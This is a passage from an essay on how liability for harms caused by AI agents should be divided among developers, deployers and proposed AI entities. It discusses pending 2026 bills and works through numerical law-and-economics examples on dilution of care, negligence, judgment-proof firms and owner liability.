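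Erdil concludes that the choice should depend on how bad the harm could be. If AI could cause losses far beyond what users can pay, the largest company involved in producing it should be liable, even though this favours big firms over small ones. If the likely harms are modest, liability should fall on whoever can most easily reduce the risk, usually the end user. He thinks most arguments about AI liability are really about how dangerous AI is. That explains much of the disagreement between Weil and Solowey, but Weil and Ramakrishnan could agree about the dangers and still disagree about who receives the benefits.

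Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, would leave much more of the division of liability to contract. Software companies already disclaim nearly all liability in their terms of service. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball doubts that courts will keep accepting this for AI, and he fears that ordinary tort liability would then badly damage American innovation. He proposes instead that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an AI agent. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of cover for routine office work and offer a hospital much less. In return for taking part, developers would be immune from tort claims.

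Ball argues that this would give business customers dependable compensation, whereas tort cases make a few lucky plaintiffs rich. Automated negotiation could also meet Erdil's first condition by making it cheap to agree on separate terms for each customer. Because the contracts would draw on quantitative models of each risk, both sides might understand the risks better than they do now. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, as they do for insurance policies, and require developers to publish basic safety information. Ball does not intend the scheme to deal with catastrophes, because he thinks managers tend to ignore such extreme costs.

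### The stranger who signed nothing

None of the three conditions holds for the warehouse. It has never dealt with the developer and may not know that the broker uses an AI agent, so it has nobody to negotiate with and no idea of the risk. If neither firm owed it anything, it would also have to pay for its own protection by offering the developer at least $30,000 for the safeguard. If 5,000 businesses were equally exposed to the agent, the safeguard would be worth only $10 a year to each of them, so none would take the time to organise the others.

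The two firms might even agree on terms that leave the warehouse worse off. Ball says his contracts could provide compensation for outsiders, but a developer that is immune from tort claims and a broker hoping for a lower price would both save money by leaving it out. In a comment on *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a reader made the related objection that the terms an outsider would accept depend on who would have to pay if there were no contract, so tort law has to determine that first.

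Lawmakers could meet the objection by requiring every contract to cover strangers' losses in full. A statute, rather than the two firms, would then determine what strangers receive, and the contract would only divide the cost. This version of Ball's idea is more defensible. Developers and their business customers can sensibly agree on who bears the customers' own losses and who finally pays when a stranger sues, as long as one of them is liable to the stranger and has the money.

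### Three pending bills

American legislators are considering three bills that divide liability in different ways, and none leaves it to contract.

| | AI Agent Accountability Act | CLAIM Act | New Jersey A5607 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senators Hawley and Murphy | Representative Trahan | Assembly members Miller, Sweeney and Danielsen |
| Developer's liability | For failing to take reasonable safeguards against hacking, if it knew or should have known that the agent could hack | Even if it took reasonable care | Even if it took all reasonable care |
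| Deployer's liability | For knowing and reckless conduct | The draft is aimed at developers | Same as the developer's, for businesses that make chatbots available |
| Harm covered | Hacking | Harm that AI agents cause, including to third parties | Injury to a chatbot's users |
| Status | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | In an Assembly committee in mid-November 2026 |

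The Hawley-Murphy bill responds to the intent requirement in the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Prosecutors must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, says he would not bring a charge under the current law. He also doubts that an amendment would help, because such laws are supposed to apply equally to every technology.

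The bill would amend the hacking law anyway. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), it would create both criminal and civil liability, and federal and state attorneys general could bring cases. An operator (whoever runs the agent) would be liable only for knowing and reckless conduct, while a developer would be liable for carelessness too. If the freight broker thoughtlessly gave its agent too much access and the agent hacked the warehouse, the broker would probably not be liable under the bill, but the developer would be if it knew the agent could hack and had left out reasonable safeguards. This puts more of the burden on developers, but it keeps the inquiry into reasonable care that Weil considers too narrow.

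Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says that the senators "announced" the bill, while *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that they have introduced it. Its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House.

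Lori Trahan's discussion draft, under which reasonable care would be no defence, comes closest to Weil's position. It is called the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, according to her press release (also carried by Targeted News Service). The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), so it is aimed at people whom contracts leave out. Trahan sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the draft is still open for comment and is not yet a bill before Congress.

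New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that providers would have a duty to ensure that their chatbots do not injure users, and would be liable even if they had not supplied the chatbot to the user directly. Users could sue for their losses and legal costs, and each breach of the bill's specific requirements could bring a civil penalty of $5,000. Sponsors introduced the bill on 5 October 2026. It passed the Assembly's public safety committee on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and went to the Appropriations Committee.

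Under the New Jersey bill, someone injured by advice from a pharmacy's chatbot could sue the pharmacy, the developer or both, without proving that either was careless. The pharmacy cannot retrain the model, so it would want the developer to agree to indemnify it. A national chain might get that agreement, but a single shop would probably have to accept the developer's standard terms. The bill's duty covers only users, so it would not help the warehouse if a chatbot's mistake cost the warehouse money.

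New Jersey legislators are also considering a fault-based alternative. According to Giella, Assembly Bill A5090, introduced in May 2026, would impose penalties of $20,000 per violation on generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain kinds of harm, with a defence for companies that had made reasonable efforts.

An earlier federal proposal, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has separate sections on developer liability, deployer liability and "unconscionable liability limitations", meaning grossly unfair contract terms that limit what a party owes. Restricting such terms could help the single pharmacy, which has little power to negotiate. According to the committee's summary, private plaintiffs and federal and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings.

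## Whether adding a liable party reduces what the others stand to lose

If a new law made an AI entity liable alongside the developer and the deployer, each firm would usually owe less in damages. Owing less can make a firm less careful. Whether it does depends on the size of the entity's share, who funded the entity, and what a firm owes when it has taken reasonable care.

### The share at which a precaution stops paying

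Suppose an accident would cost *L*, and a precaution costing *c* would lower its probability by *d*. Under Learned Hand's test, the precaution is worth taking if *dL > c*.

Under strict liability, a party that owes a fixed share *s* of the loss expects to pay *spL* without the precaution and *c + s(p − d)L* with it. The second amount is smaller only if *sdL > c*, so the party takes the precaution only if its share of the harm prevented is worth more than the precaution costs. Dividing both sides by *dL* shows that its share must exceed *c/(dL)*.

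Economists call the problem "dilution of liability". *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) illustrates it with four bystanders, any one of whom could spend $60 to prevent $100 of expected harm. If all four split the damages equally, each would save only $25 by spending $60, so nobody acts.

### A developer, a deployer and an AI entity

Suppose a large freight company runs a developer's AI booking agent, which has a 10% chance each year of causing strangers a $10 million loss. Both firms can pay in full. The developer can test the agent more thoroughly for $180,000, which would cut the probability of the loss by 4 percentage points and prevent $400,000 of expected harm. The freight company, as deployer, can monitor the agent for $130,000, which would cut the probability by 3 points and prevent $300,000. The two reductions add together, so neither firm's decision depends on what the other does.

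Both precautions are worth taking. Together they cost $310,000, lower the probability to 3%, and reduce expected harm from $1 million to $300,000.

If the two firms each bear half of any loss, both take care. Testing costs the developer $180,000 and saves it $200,000, half of $400,000. Monitoring costs the deployer $130,000 and saves it $150,000, half of $300,000.

Now suppose a statute assigns 20% of the liability to an AI entity funded by outsiders and 40% to each firm. Testing would save the developer only $160,000 in expected liability (40% of $400,000), which is less than testing costs, so the developer stops testing. Monitoring would save the deployer only $120,000 (40% of $300,000), also less than its cost, so the deployer stops monitoring. Expected harm returns to $1 million a year. The firms save $310,000 on precautions, but expected harm to strangers rises by $700,000, leaving society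 $390,000 a year worse off. Any victim still collects the full $10 million, $2 million of it from the entity.

The developer needs a share of at least *c/(dL)*, or 45% ($180,000 divided by $400,000), to have a reason to test, and the deployer needs at least 43.3% to have a reason to monitor. If the firms divide equally whatever the entity doesn't bear, the developer stops testing once the entity's share passes 10%, and the deployer stops monitoring once it passes about 13%. The neglect that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts from a party with nothing at stake can therefore also come from a party with a lot at stake, since each firm here does nothing even though it could still owe $4 million.

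An AI entity that responded to liability might make up some of the difference by taking precautions itself. To leave society no worse off, those precautions would have to prevent $390,000 more harm each year than they cost. But by the same formula, an entity with a 20% share would take only precautions that prevent harm worth more than five times their cost.

A more serious qualification is that the firms might strike a deal. At 40/40/20, testing would cost the developer $20,000 more than it saves the developer, but it would also save the deployer $160,000, so the deployer should be willing to pay the developer a little over $20,000 to test. The developer could cover the deployer's $10,000 shortfall on monitoring in the same way. Two firms that bargained perfectly would act like one firm with an 80% share, and would give up testing only if the entity's share passed 55%.

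*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) uses a similar idea in a model of an AI supply chain. Only the downstream firms bear the cost of accidents, but they may pay the model's supplier for additional safety training. So care is lost at 40/40/20 only if something prevents such a bargain. The obstacle could be the cost of negotiating, as in Erdil's analysis, or the difficulty of checking performance, since a developer that pays for monitoring can't easily tell whether anyone is doing it.

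### Where the entity's money comes from

In the calculation, outsiders fund the entity, but under Delaware's draft bill, for example, its owner would fund it. If the deployer owns the entity and must replace whatever it pays out, the deployer bears both its own 40% and the entity's 20%.

| Who finally bears the loss | Testing saves the developer (cost $180,000) | Monitoring saves the deployer (cost $130,000) | Precautions taken | Expected harm |
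|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer 50%, deployer 50% | $200,000 | $150,000 | Both | $300,000 |
| Developer 40%, deployer 40%, outsiders 20% | $160,000 | $120,000 | Neither | $1,000,000 |
| Developer 40%, deployer 60% | $160,000 | $180,000 | Monitoring | $700,000 |
| Developer 60%, deployer 40% | $240,000 | $120,000 | Testing | $600,000 |
| Developer 47.5%, deployer 47.5%, outsiders 5% | $190,000 | $142,500 | Both | $300,000 |

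In the third row, the deployer funds the entity. The deployer has more reason to monitor than it did at 50/50, but the developer still has too little incentive to test, so it stops testing. In the fourth row, the developer funds the entity instead, so the developer tests and the deployer stops monitoring. Requiring an owner to fund its AI entity therefore answers the objection that the owner will be careless, but not the same objection about the other firm. If both firms fund the entity equally, each again bears half the final burden, and the entity changes nothing.

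An agent's earnings are not independent money if its owner would otherwise have kept them, because the owner loses a dollar for every dollar the agent pays. A taxpayer-supported fund is independent, and so is a flat-rate industry levy, since a firm pays the same levy whether or not it tests.

In the last row, outsiders supply only $500,000 and liability is joint and several. The entity owes $2 million, its 20% share, but can pay only a quarter of that. The victim collects the missing $1.5 million from the two firms, which divide it equally. Each firm pays $4 million plus $750,000, or 47.5% of the loss, and both take care. Under several-only liability, the victim would not recover the $1.5 million, each firm would still owe 40%, and neither would take care.

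A small outside fund is therefore better for the firms' incentives than a large one. With joint and several liability, the developer keeps testing as long as the fund contains no more than $1 million, but both firms stop when it contains $2 million.

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, proposes joint and several liability where two or more parties carelessly deployed or used a generative AI system and together caused one indivisible harm. It describes blame shifting from the company that deployed the system to the person who used it, who usually has less money to pay a victim. The results also suggest that jurors are unlikely to invent fault in a rich but innocent deployer to make sure that somebody can pay, which is an obvious worry about joint and several liability.

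### Why no division of one loss gives everybody full incentives

At 50/50 both firms took care, but only because their precautions were unusually good value, each preventing more than twice what it cost. If testing had cost $250,000, its $400,000 benefit would still have well exceeded the cost, yet a developer with half the liability would have skipped it. Sharing a loss between two human parties already dilutes their incentives to take care, and adding an AI entity dilutes them further.

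When *n* parties bear equal shares of liability, none of them will take a precaution unless it prevents harm worth more than *n* times its cost. If an outside fund bears a share *a* and two firms split the rest equally, the ratio of harm prevented to cost must exceed *2/(1 − a)*. A 20% share for the fund therefore raises the threshold from 2 to 2.5. Testing has a ratio of about 2.2 and monitoring about 2.3, which is why a modest share was enough to stop the firms from doing either.

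The general result comes from Holmstrom (1982), *Moral Hazard in Teams*, which studies people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each of them works. Holmstrom shows that if the members divide exactly what the team produces, no way of dividing it will lead all of them to put in the best amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, proves this theorem step by step.

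The theorem carries over to accidents if we read "output" as the harm avoided. Suppose the developer and the deployer can each adjust their care by small amounts and have each reached the best level, where the last $1,000 of care prevents exactly $1,000 of expected harm. If one of them cuts its care by $1,000, expected harm rises by $1,000, but a court that sees only the accident can't tell which firm cut back. To deter both firms, the rule has to raise each one's expected bill by at least $1,000. The two bills would then rise by at least $2,000 together, while the expected loss being divided has risen by only $1,000.

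Each firm's private calculation matches society's only if its share of the loss, *s*, equals 1, but the two firms' shares of one loss must add up to 1, not 2. Border shows that irregular rules, such as one where the amount a firm owes jumps at a threshold, can't solve this problem either.

The theorem does not apply if a court considers what each party did, as it does under negligence, instead of dividing the loss based on the outcome alone. It also does not apply if the law makes the parties pay more in total than the loss.

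### When careful firms owe nothing

Suppose the shares stay at 40/40/20, but a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing, while a careless firm owes 40% of the whole loss. Under Learned Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the developer to test and the deployer to monitor, because each precaution costs less than the harm it prevents.

If the deployer monitors and the developer doesn't test, the probability of an accident is 7% and expected harm is $700,000. The developer's 40% share is $280,000. Testing costs $180,000 and leaves the developer owing nothing, so it tests. If the developer tests and the deployer doesn't monitor, expected harm is $600,000 and the deployer's 40% share is $240,000, which is more than the $130,000 cost of monitoring. If neither takes care, each owes 40% of $1 million, or $400,000, so taking care saves a firm even more when the other is careless. Both firms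 therefore take care, although the same shares led them not to under strict liability.

Testing saves the developer more under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $160,000, which is the developer's share of the harm prevented. Under negligence, it saves another $120,000, because a developer that tests does not owe its share of the $300,000 of harm that would remain even if everyone were careful.

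Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, reached a stronger result. If courts know the best level of care and require exactly that, all parties will take that care under any rule for dividing damages among those who are careless. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, restates and proves this result. The freight example can illustrate the two steps of the proof without an AI entity.

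If the deployer is careful, a careless developer would be the only party at fault and would owe all $700,000 of expected harm, so it prefers to spend $180,000 on testing. The same reasoning applies to the deployer, so care by both is stable. If both are careless, together they owe the entire $1 million of expected harm. Both would stay careless only if each expected to pay less in damages than its care would cost, which would put their total damages below $310,000, the combined cost of their care. So however a court divides the $1 million, at least one of them would do better by taking care.

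Giving an AI entity a 20% share weakens neither step much. It would reduce what a lone careless developer owes from $700,000 to $560,000, and what two careless firms owe from $1 million to $800,000.

Kornhauser and Revesz (1989), in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, showed that several rules common-law courts use don't give efficient incentives. Their later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), summarises the results using two firms that dump waste in the same landfill. Under a negligence rule with joint and several liability, a firm that dumps too much while the other is careful pays for all the additional damage, so both dump the right amount. With several-only liability, it pays only in proportion to its waste. The rest is the careful firm's share, but the careful firm owes nothing, so the victim bears that loss. The careless firm therefore has too little reason to dump less.

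That problem can reappear with AI agents if courts charge a careless firm only for the harm that care would have prevented. When the deployer monitors, the harm that testing would have prevented is $400,000. With a several-only share of 40%, a careless developer owes $160,000, which is less than the $180,000 cost of testing, so it doesn't test. Joint and several liability would raise what it owes to as much as $400,000. Even when a careless developer owes its share of the whole $700,000 loss, under several-only liability it stops testing if that share falls below about 26% ($180,000 out of $700,000).

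### When courts misjudge care

Courts don't know the best level of care for an AI agent, and they can misjudge what a firm did. Suppose a court has a 30% chance of finding the developer careless when the developer tested properly, and only a 70% chance when it didn't test. The deployer monitors the agent in either case.

| | Developer's share is 50% | Developer's share is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, plus a 30% chance of owing its share of $300,000 | $225,000 | $216,000 |
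| No testing, and a 70% chance of owing its share of $700,000 | $245,000 | $196,000 |
| Cheaper choice | Test | Don't test |

With these errors, the negligence rule no longer cancels the effect of the AI entity's share. The developer does the testing when the two firms bear the whole loss but stops when the entity takes 20% of it, which raises expected harm from $300,000 to $700,000. The 30% error rate is a guess, but a plausible one for a technology whose testing standards change every few months.

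Court errors can also lead firms to take more care. Golding points out that a firm facing an imprecise court can lower its chance of being held careless by doing more than the law requires. This may offset the weaker incentive that comes with a smaller share of liability. If the court's errors aren't too large, some standard of care will usually produce the right result under any given sharing rule, though the standard may differ between rules. A legislature that added an AI entity as a liable party might therefore need courts to demand more care from developers and deployers, even though the presence of another defendant could make juries more lenient toward them.

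Golding's other case, in which the firm knows something the court doesn't, fits AI developers better. His example is a car maker that knows how much fuel efficiency it would have to give up to make a particular model safer, while a court can only guess. If the court sets a low standard, firms that could cheaply do more have no reason to exceed it. If it sets a high one, firms for which care is expensive either spend too much or fall short of the standard and pay damages. The sharing rule matters again for firms that choose to fall short, because it determines how careful they will be.

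Causation can also be hard to prove. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* describes cases in which either of two careless parties would have caused all the harm alone, so that neither was necessary for it. If an AI entity's agent would have broken into the warehouse anyway, a careless deployer could argue that its own carelessness was not necessary for the harm. That defence would fail if the court applied the doctrine of material contribution.

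### Shares that change with conduct

So far the percentages have been fixed. But a jury that assigns 40% to a careless developer might well assign less to a careful one, which gives the developer another incentive to take care. Golding calls fixed shares "mechanical contribution" and shares that depend on each party's care "judgmental contribution". He proves that the best judgmental rule is never worse than the best mechanical rule, and is often better.

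Dividing liability by conduct works perfectly in one case, when each party adds a separate amount to the risk. If two hunters each fire a shot and one shot hits a bystander, making each hunter pay in proportion to the risk he added gives both full incentives to take care. A hunter who fired two shots while the other fired one would pay two-thirds.

The freight example has the same structure. Missing tests add 4 percentage points to the probability of an accident, missing monitoring adds 3, and the last 3 remain whatever the firms do. If the AI entity is responsible for those last 3 points and neither firm takes care, the shares are 40% for the developer, 30% for the deployer and 30% for the entity. The entity has a larger share than before, and outsiders can fund all of it. But if the developer tests, its share falls from 40% to zero and its expected bill from $400,000 to zero. This saving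 equals the full value of testing to society, so the developer tests, and the deployer monitors for the same reason.

On this reasoning, the effect on precautions depends on whether the entity's share absorbs harm that the firms could have prevented. A 30% share made up only of unpreventable risk leaves both precautions in place, even though a 20% share of all the harm stopped them. But the court has to work out how many points of risk to attribute to each party, and the developer will argue that most of them were beyond its control.

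Proportional shares also fail when one party's conduct makes the other's more dangerous. Kornhauser and Revesz assume that each additional unit of waste does more damage than the last. Suppose the damage in millions of dollars is the square of the number of tonnes dumped. Two firms that dump one tonne each cause $4 million of damage and pay $2 million each. If one of them dumps a second tonne, the damage rises by $5 million to $9 million. That firm pays two-thirds of the total, or $6 million, so its bill rises by only $4 million. The other firm pays the remaining $1 million of the increase, for waste it didn't dump. Strict liability then deters too little, and since both firms can pay, it makes no difference whether liability is several-only or joint and several.

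Miceli and Segerson's 1991 solution, as the survey describes it, would charge each firm for the damage its own waste added. In the one-tonne case, each firm added $3 million to the $1 million the other would have caused alone. Together the firms would again pay more than the loss, $6 million for $4 million of damage.

### Too many agents

Even a perfectly accurate negligence rule doesn't limit how many risky tests or booking agents a careful firm runs. If the deployer would make $200,000 from the agent after paying for monitoring, it will run it even though strangers can still expect $300,000 of harm each year, and it would run fifty such agents if it could.

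*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) explains this with taxis. Under negligence, drivers who take reasonable care don't pay for the pedestrians they still hit, so competition keeps fares below the true cost of a ride, passengers take too many rides, and there are too many accidents. Under strict liability, fares include the accident costs and people take fewer rides. But Shavell proves that no rule that depends only on care and harm can lead injurers to drive the right amount and pedestrians to walk the right amount. As in Holmstrom's problem, but with the victim as a member of the team, each would have to bear the whole loss.

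An AI entity could be useful as a party that pays only when every human party has been careful. *Liability for robots II*, by Guerra and colleagues, proposes a similar role for the robot's manufacturer. Negligent operators and victims would pay for the accidents they cause, and the manufacturer would pay for accidents in which nobody was negligent. Parisi's *Liability or no liability?* explores extending the manufacturer's role to other third parties.

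Suppose the deployer funds such an entity. If both firms are careful, the deployer spends $130,000 on monitoring and expects to put $300,000 into the entity, for a total of $430,000. If it stopped monitoring, it would be the only careless party and would owe $600,000, so it monitors. The developer tests because testing costs $180,000, while it would owe $700,000 if it were the only careless party. Because each agent costs the deployer $300,000 in expected payments, the deployer won't run one that would earn only $200,000. If outsiders funded the entity instead, both firms would be just as careful under this design, but the deployer would run too many agents.

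This still depends on the court's judgement of who was careful. A careless developer could shift its liability to the entity by persuading the court that it had been careful, so it would have the familiar incentive to blame the machine.

### Making each party pay the whole loss

The remaining way to avoid the problem in Holmstrom's theorem is to make the parties pay more in total than the loss. Suppose the developer, the deployer and the AI entity must each pay $10 million after an accident that causes a $10 million loss. The victim gets $10 million and the state keeps the other $20 million. Testing saves the developer the full $400,000 it prevents, and monitoring saves the deployer the full $300,000, so both take care. Nobody needs to judge their conduct, and adding another liable party doesn't reduce what the others owe.

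The theory of teams has an equivalent. In Border's version, every member gets a bonus if the team reaches its target and nothing if it falls short, so money has to be thrown away after a failure. Holmstrom would give that money to an outsider who doesn't work in the team. In a liability system, the outsider would be the state.

Shavell's *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that when self-driving cars collide, their owners pay damages to the state instead of to each other. Suppose two such cars collide and each suffers $25,000 of damage. Under ordinary strict liability, each owner pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000, so each bears half of the $50,000 total, as if there were no liability. If they pay the state, each bears the full $50,000, made up of $25,000 in damages and $25,000 in uncompensated repairs. Each then has the right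 incentives to demand a safe car and to limit how far it travels. The proposal suits accidents in which both parties were operating dangerous machines. It would be harsh on a warehouse that had no AI agent and received nothing for its deleted records, so in that case the victim would have to be paid first.

Charging everyone in full can drive developers out of the market. The developer in the freight example would spend $180,000 on testing and still expect to pay $300,000 in damages, for a total of $480,000, compared with $330,000 under a 50/50 split. A developer earning $400,000 from the agent would then leave the market, even if the agent were worth having. *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (Cooter and Porat, 2005) treats this as a decisive objection to holding everyone strictly liable for the whole harm. In its example of five factories polluting the same air, each would pay 500 for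 causing 100 of harm.

Their alternative charges each party only for the amount by which total harm exceeds the best achievable level. If five factories discharge 600 units of pollution into a river and the target is 500, each is liable for the whole excess of 100. Each factory has a full incentive to cut back, and none owes anything once the total falls to 500. The authorities have to measure only total pollution, not each factory's share, but they must calculate the right target, and the scheme works only if there aren't too many factories.

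This scheme works badly for rare accidents. The best achievable harm in the freight example averages $300,000 a year, but in any given year the harm is either nothing or $10 million. After an accident each firm would owe $9.7 million, which at a 3% probability comes to $291,000 a year on average, almost as much as under the simpler rule. Averaging over thousands of agents would solve this, but it would also make thousands of deployers liable for each other's mistakes. Rasmusen (1987) points out in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that Holmstrom's solution doesn't generally work when the team's members dislike risk, as a small deployer facing a $10 million bill surely would.

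The other weakness is collusion. Cooter and Porat show that when everyone pays for all the harm, preventing harm saves the parties, in total, several times the value of that harm, so they'll take too much care if they can cooperate. Suppose a third precaution would cost $250,000 and prevent $200,000 of harm. It isn't worth buying, and neither firm would buy it alone. But it would save the two firms $400,000 in total, so they would buy it together. A deployer that also funds the AI entity would pay twice for each accident, so it would overspend on precautions even without cooperating with another firm. Firms could also owe less by merging, since a single company would owe $10 million where two had owed $20 million.

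Collusion with the victim would do more damage to safety. After an accident, the two firms owe a total of $20 million, of which the victim receives $10 million. If they offer the victim $12 million to keep quiet, all three are better off and the state never learns of the accident. A firm that expected such a settlement would plan to pay about $6 million instead of $10 million. In the freight example, that is still enough to make both firms take care. But if the victim would accept $8 million to avoid years in court, each firm would bear 40% of the loss, and both would stop taking care.

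## What happens when a liable party cannot pay

In the freight example, the developer and the deployer could each pay a $10 million judgment. Many AI companies couldn't, and most AI entities probably couldn't either. A firm that can't pay for an accident has less reason to prevent it, even if it is the only party liable.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gives the example of a person who has $30,000 and might cause a $100,000 accident. A $30,000 judgment would take everything the person has, and so would a $100,000 one, so the person takes care as if the accident would do only $30,000 of damage. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because $100 million is the most it could lose.

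### How much a firm must own before it takes care

Suppose the developer alone is strictly liable. Testing costs $180,000 and cuts the yearly probability of a $10 million loss from 10% to 6%. If the developer's assets, *A*, are smaller than the loss, it expects to pay 0.10*A* without testing and 0.06*A* with it. Testing saves it 0.04*A*, which is more than $180,000 only if *A* is more than $4.5 million.

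In general, a firm that can't cover the loss from an accident takes a precaution only if *A ≥ c/d*, where *A* is the firm's assets, *c* is the cost of the precaution and *d* is how much it reduces the probability of the accident. The size of the loss doesn't affect the decision. If *c/d* for testing is more than $3 million, a developer with $3 million will skip it whether the accident would cost $10 million or $10 billion. The same reasoning underlies Weil's point that a bankrupt developer loses no more if the death toll doubles.

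The threshold of $4.5 million is 45% of the loss, which matches the smallest share of liability at which a solvent developer would test. A shortage of assets reduces what the developer stands to lose, just as assigning a share of liability to an AI entity does, except that the victim bears the missing part. The developer loses the smaller of its share and its assets. If it owes half the loss, it still needs at least $4.5 million in assets to have a reason to test, and if it owes 40%, it won't test however rich it is.

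Assets here mean everything the owners stand to lose, including the value of the business. A startup with $2 million in the bank and a valuation of $1 billion has far more than $2 million at stake, because its investors could lose the whole company to a large judgment. That gives it a strong reason to be careful, but the reason becomes much weaker if the company's prospects fade.

Shavell assumes that care takes effort, not money. If the developer pays for testing in cash, less money is left for victims to collect after an accident, so they in effect bear a little of the cost. In the example, this lowers the threshold only slightly, to about $4.2 million. MacMinn (2002) points out in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that how negligence compares with strict liability also depends on whether care costs money.

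Shavell finds that negligence gives defendants who cannot pay in full a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does. Under strict liability, testing only lowers the chance that the developer will lose its assets, *A*. Under negligence, a developer that tests owes nothing, so testing removes the 10% chance of losing *A* and is worth its $180,000 cost once *A* exceeds $1.8 million. A developer with $3 million would therefore test under negligence but not under strict liability.

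This advantage shrinks when courts make mistakes. Suppose the court again has a 30% chance of finding a careful developer careless and a 70% chance of catching a careless one. The developer then needs about $3.5 million before it tests, which is still less than under strict liability but nearly twice what it would need with a perfect court.

Negligence also doesn't limit how many agents a careful firm runs, and the same problem returns under strict liability when a firm has too few assets to cover the harm. Suppose a firm with $2 million tests and monitors an agent, leaving a 3% chance each year of a $10 million loss. The expected harm to strangers is $300,000 a year, but the firm can pay at most $2 million, so it expects to pay only $60,000 a year and will run the agent for a profit of $100,000.

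### Precautions that make an accident smaller

Some precautions, such as backups, limit the damage from an accident instead of making one less likely. Suppose backups cost $50,000 a year and would cut the loss from $10 million to $4 million. If the probability of an accident is 10% a year, they would prevent $600,000 of expected harm annually. A developer with $3 million gains nothing from them, because an accident would bankrupt it either way. If the backups cut the loss to $2 million, the developer would keep $1 million after an accident. That benefit is worth $100,000 a year to the developer, so it would buy the backups.

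A firm with few assets may even prefer the more dangerous of two designs. Suppose a developer with $3 million can run each customer's agent on a separate server, with a 10% yearly chance of a $3 million accident, or run them all on one well-guarded server, with a 3% chance of a $30 million accident. The separate servers cause $300,000 of expected harm a year and the shared one $900,000. But the developer can pay at most $3 million for either accident, so it expects to pay $300,000 a year with separate servers and only $90,000 with a shared one. Liability would therefore push it towards the shared server, where an accident is less likely but far larger.

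### Becoming judgment-proof on purpose

A rich company can make itself judgment-proof by moving the risk into a subsidiary. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets runs its agent directly under strict liability. It spends $180,000 a year on testing and expects to pay $600,000 in damages, a total of $780,000. If it moves the agent into a subsidiary with $1 million in assets, testing is no longer worthwhile, and the subsidiary expects to lose only $100,000 a year. This saves the developer $680,000 a year, but expected harm rises from $600,000 to $1 million, and victims bear $900,000 of it.

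A developer has much less reason to use a subsidiary with few assets under negligence. If it ran the agent directly, it would spend $180,000 on testing and owe no damages. Using the subsidiary would save it only $80,000, and the developer would still be liable for its own carelessness. Moving risk into such a subsidiary pays best when the owner would otherwise be strictly liable, or when nobody can prove what the owner did wrong.

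A chemical company's subsidiary needs a plant, permits and managers, and it may lose the parent's expertise. If the parent's managers run the plant themselves, a court may hold the parent liable for what they did. An AI entity would avoid most of these problems. Its manager is software, which the owner can copy for almost nothing, along with all its expertise. The software can also make the daily decisions, so nobody at the parent has to do anything that a court might treat as running the subsidiary.

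An owner could also divide the same money among many entities. One company that runs 100 agents and has $10 million could pay for a $10 million accident. If the owner instead set up 100 entities, each with one agent and $100,000, the victim of one agent could collect only $100,000. The split also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a safeguard costs $2,000 per agent and lowers each agent's chance of a $10 million accident by 0.1 percentage points. It reduces the single company's expected liability by $10,000 per agent, so the company buys it, but it reduces each small entity's by only $100, so they have no financial reason to. Delaware's draft would make splitting the money more expensive because every AIC would need its own minimum capital, but how much more depends on how high the minimum is set.

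Debt can also leave a firm unable to pay for the harm it causes. A lender with security over a firm's equipment normally collects before accident victims do, so a firm could use $5 million worth of computers and still have nothing left to compensate a warehouse whose records it had deleted.

### Making owners, lenders and customers pay

If the firm can't pay, the law can also hold liable another party that can. Shavell notes that this reduces risk to the extent that the added party has assets at stake and can control what the firm does. Owners, lenders and customers meet those two conditions to very different degrees.

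Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman, two American law professors, proposed in 1991 to abolish limited liability for torts. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to its holding. In the example, after a $10 million accident, a parent that owned the whole $1 million subsidiary would owe the other $9 million, so it would gain nothing by having set the subsidiary up. An investor with 1% of the shares would owe $90,000. Because no shareholder would have to cover another's part, investors wouldn't need to know how rich the others were.

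When a company cannot pay damages, collecting them from its shareholders is difficult. A claimant might have to pursue thousands of small investors, some of them abroad, and shares in dangerous businesses might end up with people who have no assets to pay with. Another approach is to focus liability on shareholders who can control the company, as the title of Mendelson's *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* suggests. That reduces the number of defendants and spares passive investors, but can lead to disputes about who had control.

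These objections are weaker for AI entities than for large public companies, because an AIC has a single owner, which chose the agent. But that owner may be another company with few assets, so liability would have to pass up the chain of owners until it reached one that could pay. Owner liability could also be hard on startups. A venture fund that owns 20% of a developer could owe nearly $200 million if the developer caused a $1 billion loss, so funds might invest only in companies rich enough to pay for their own accidents.

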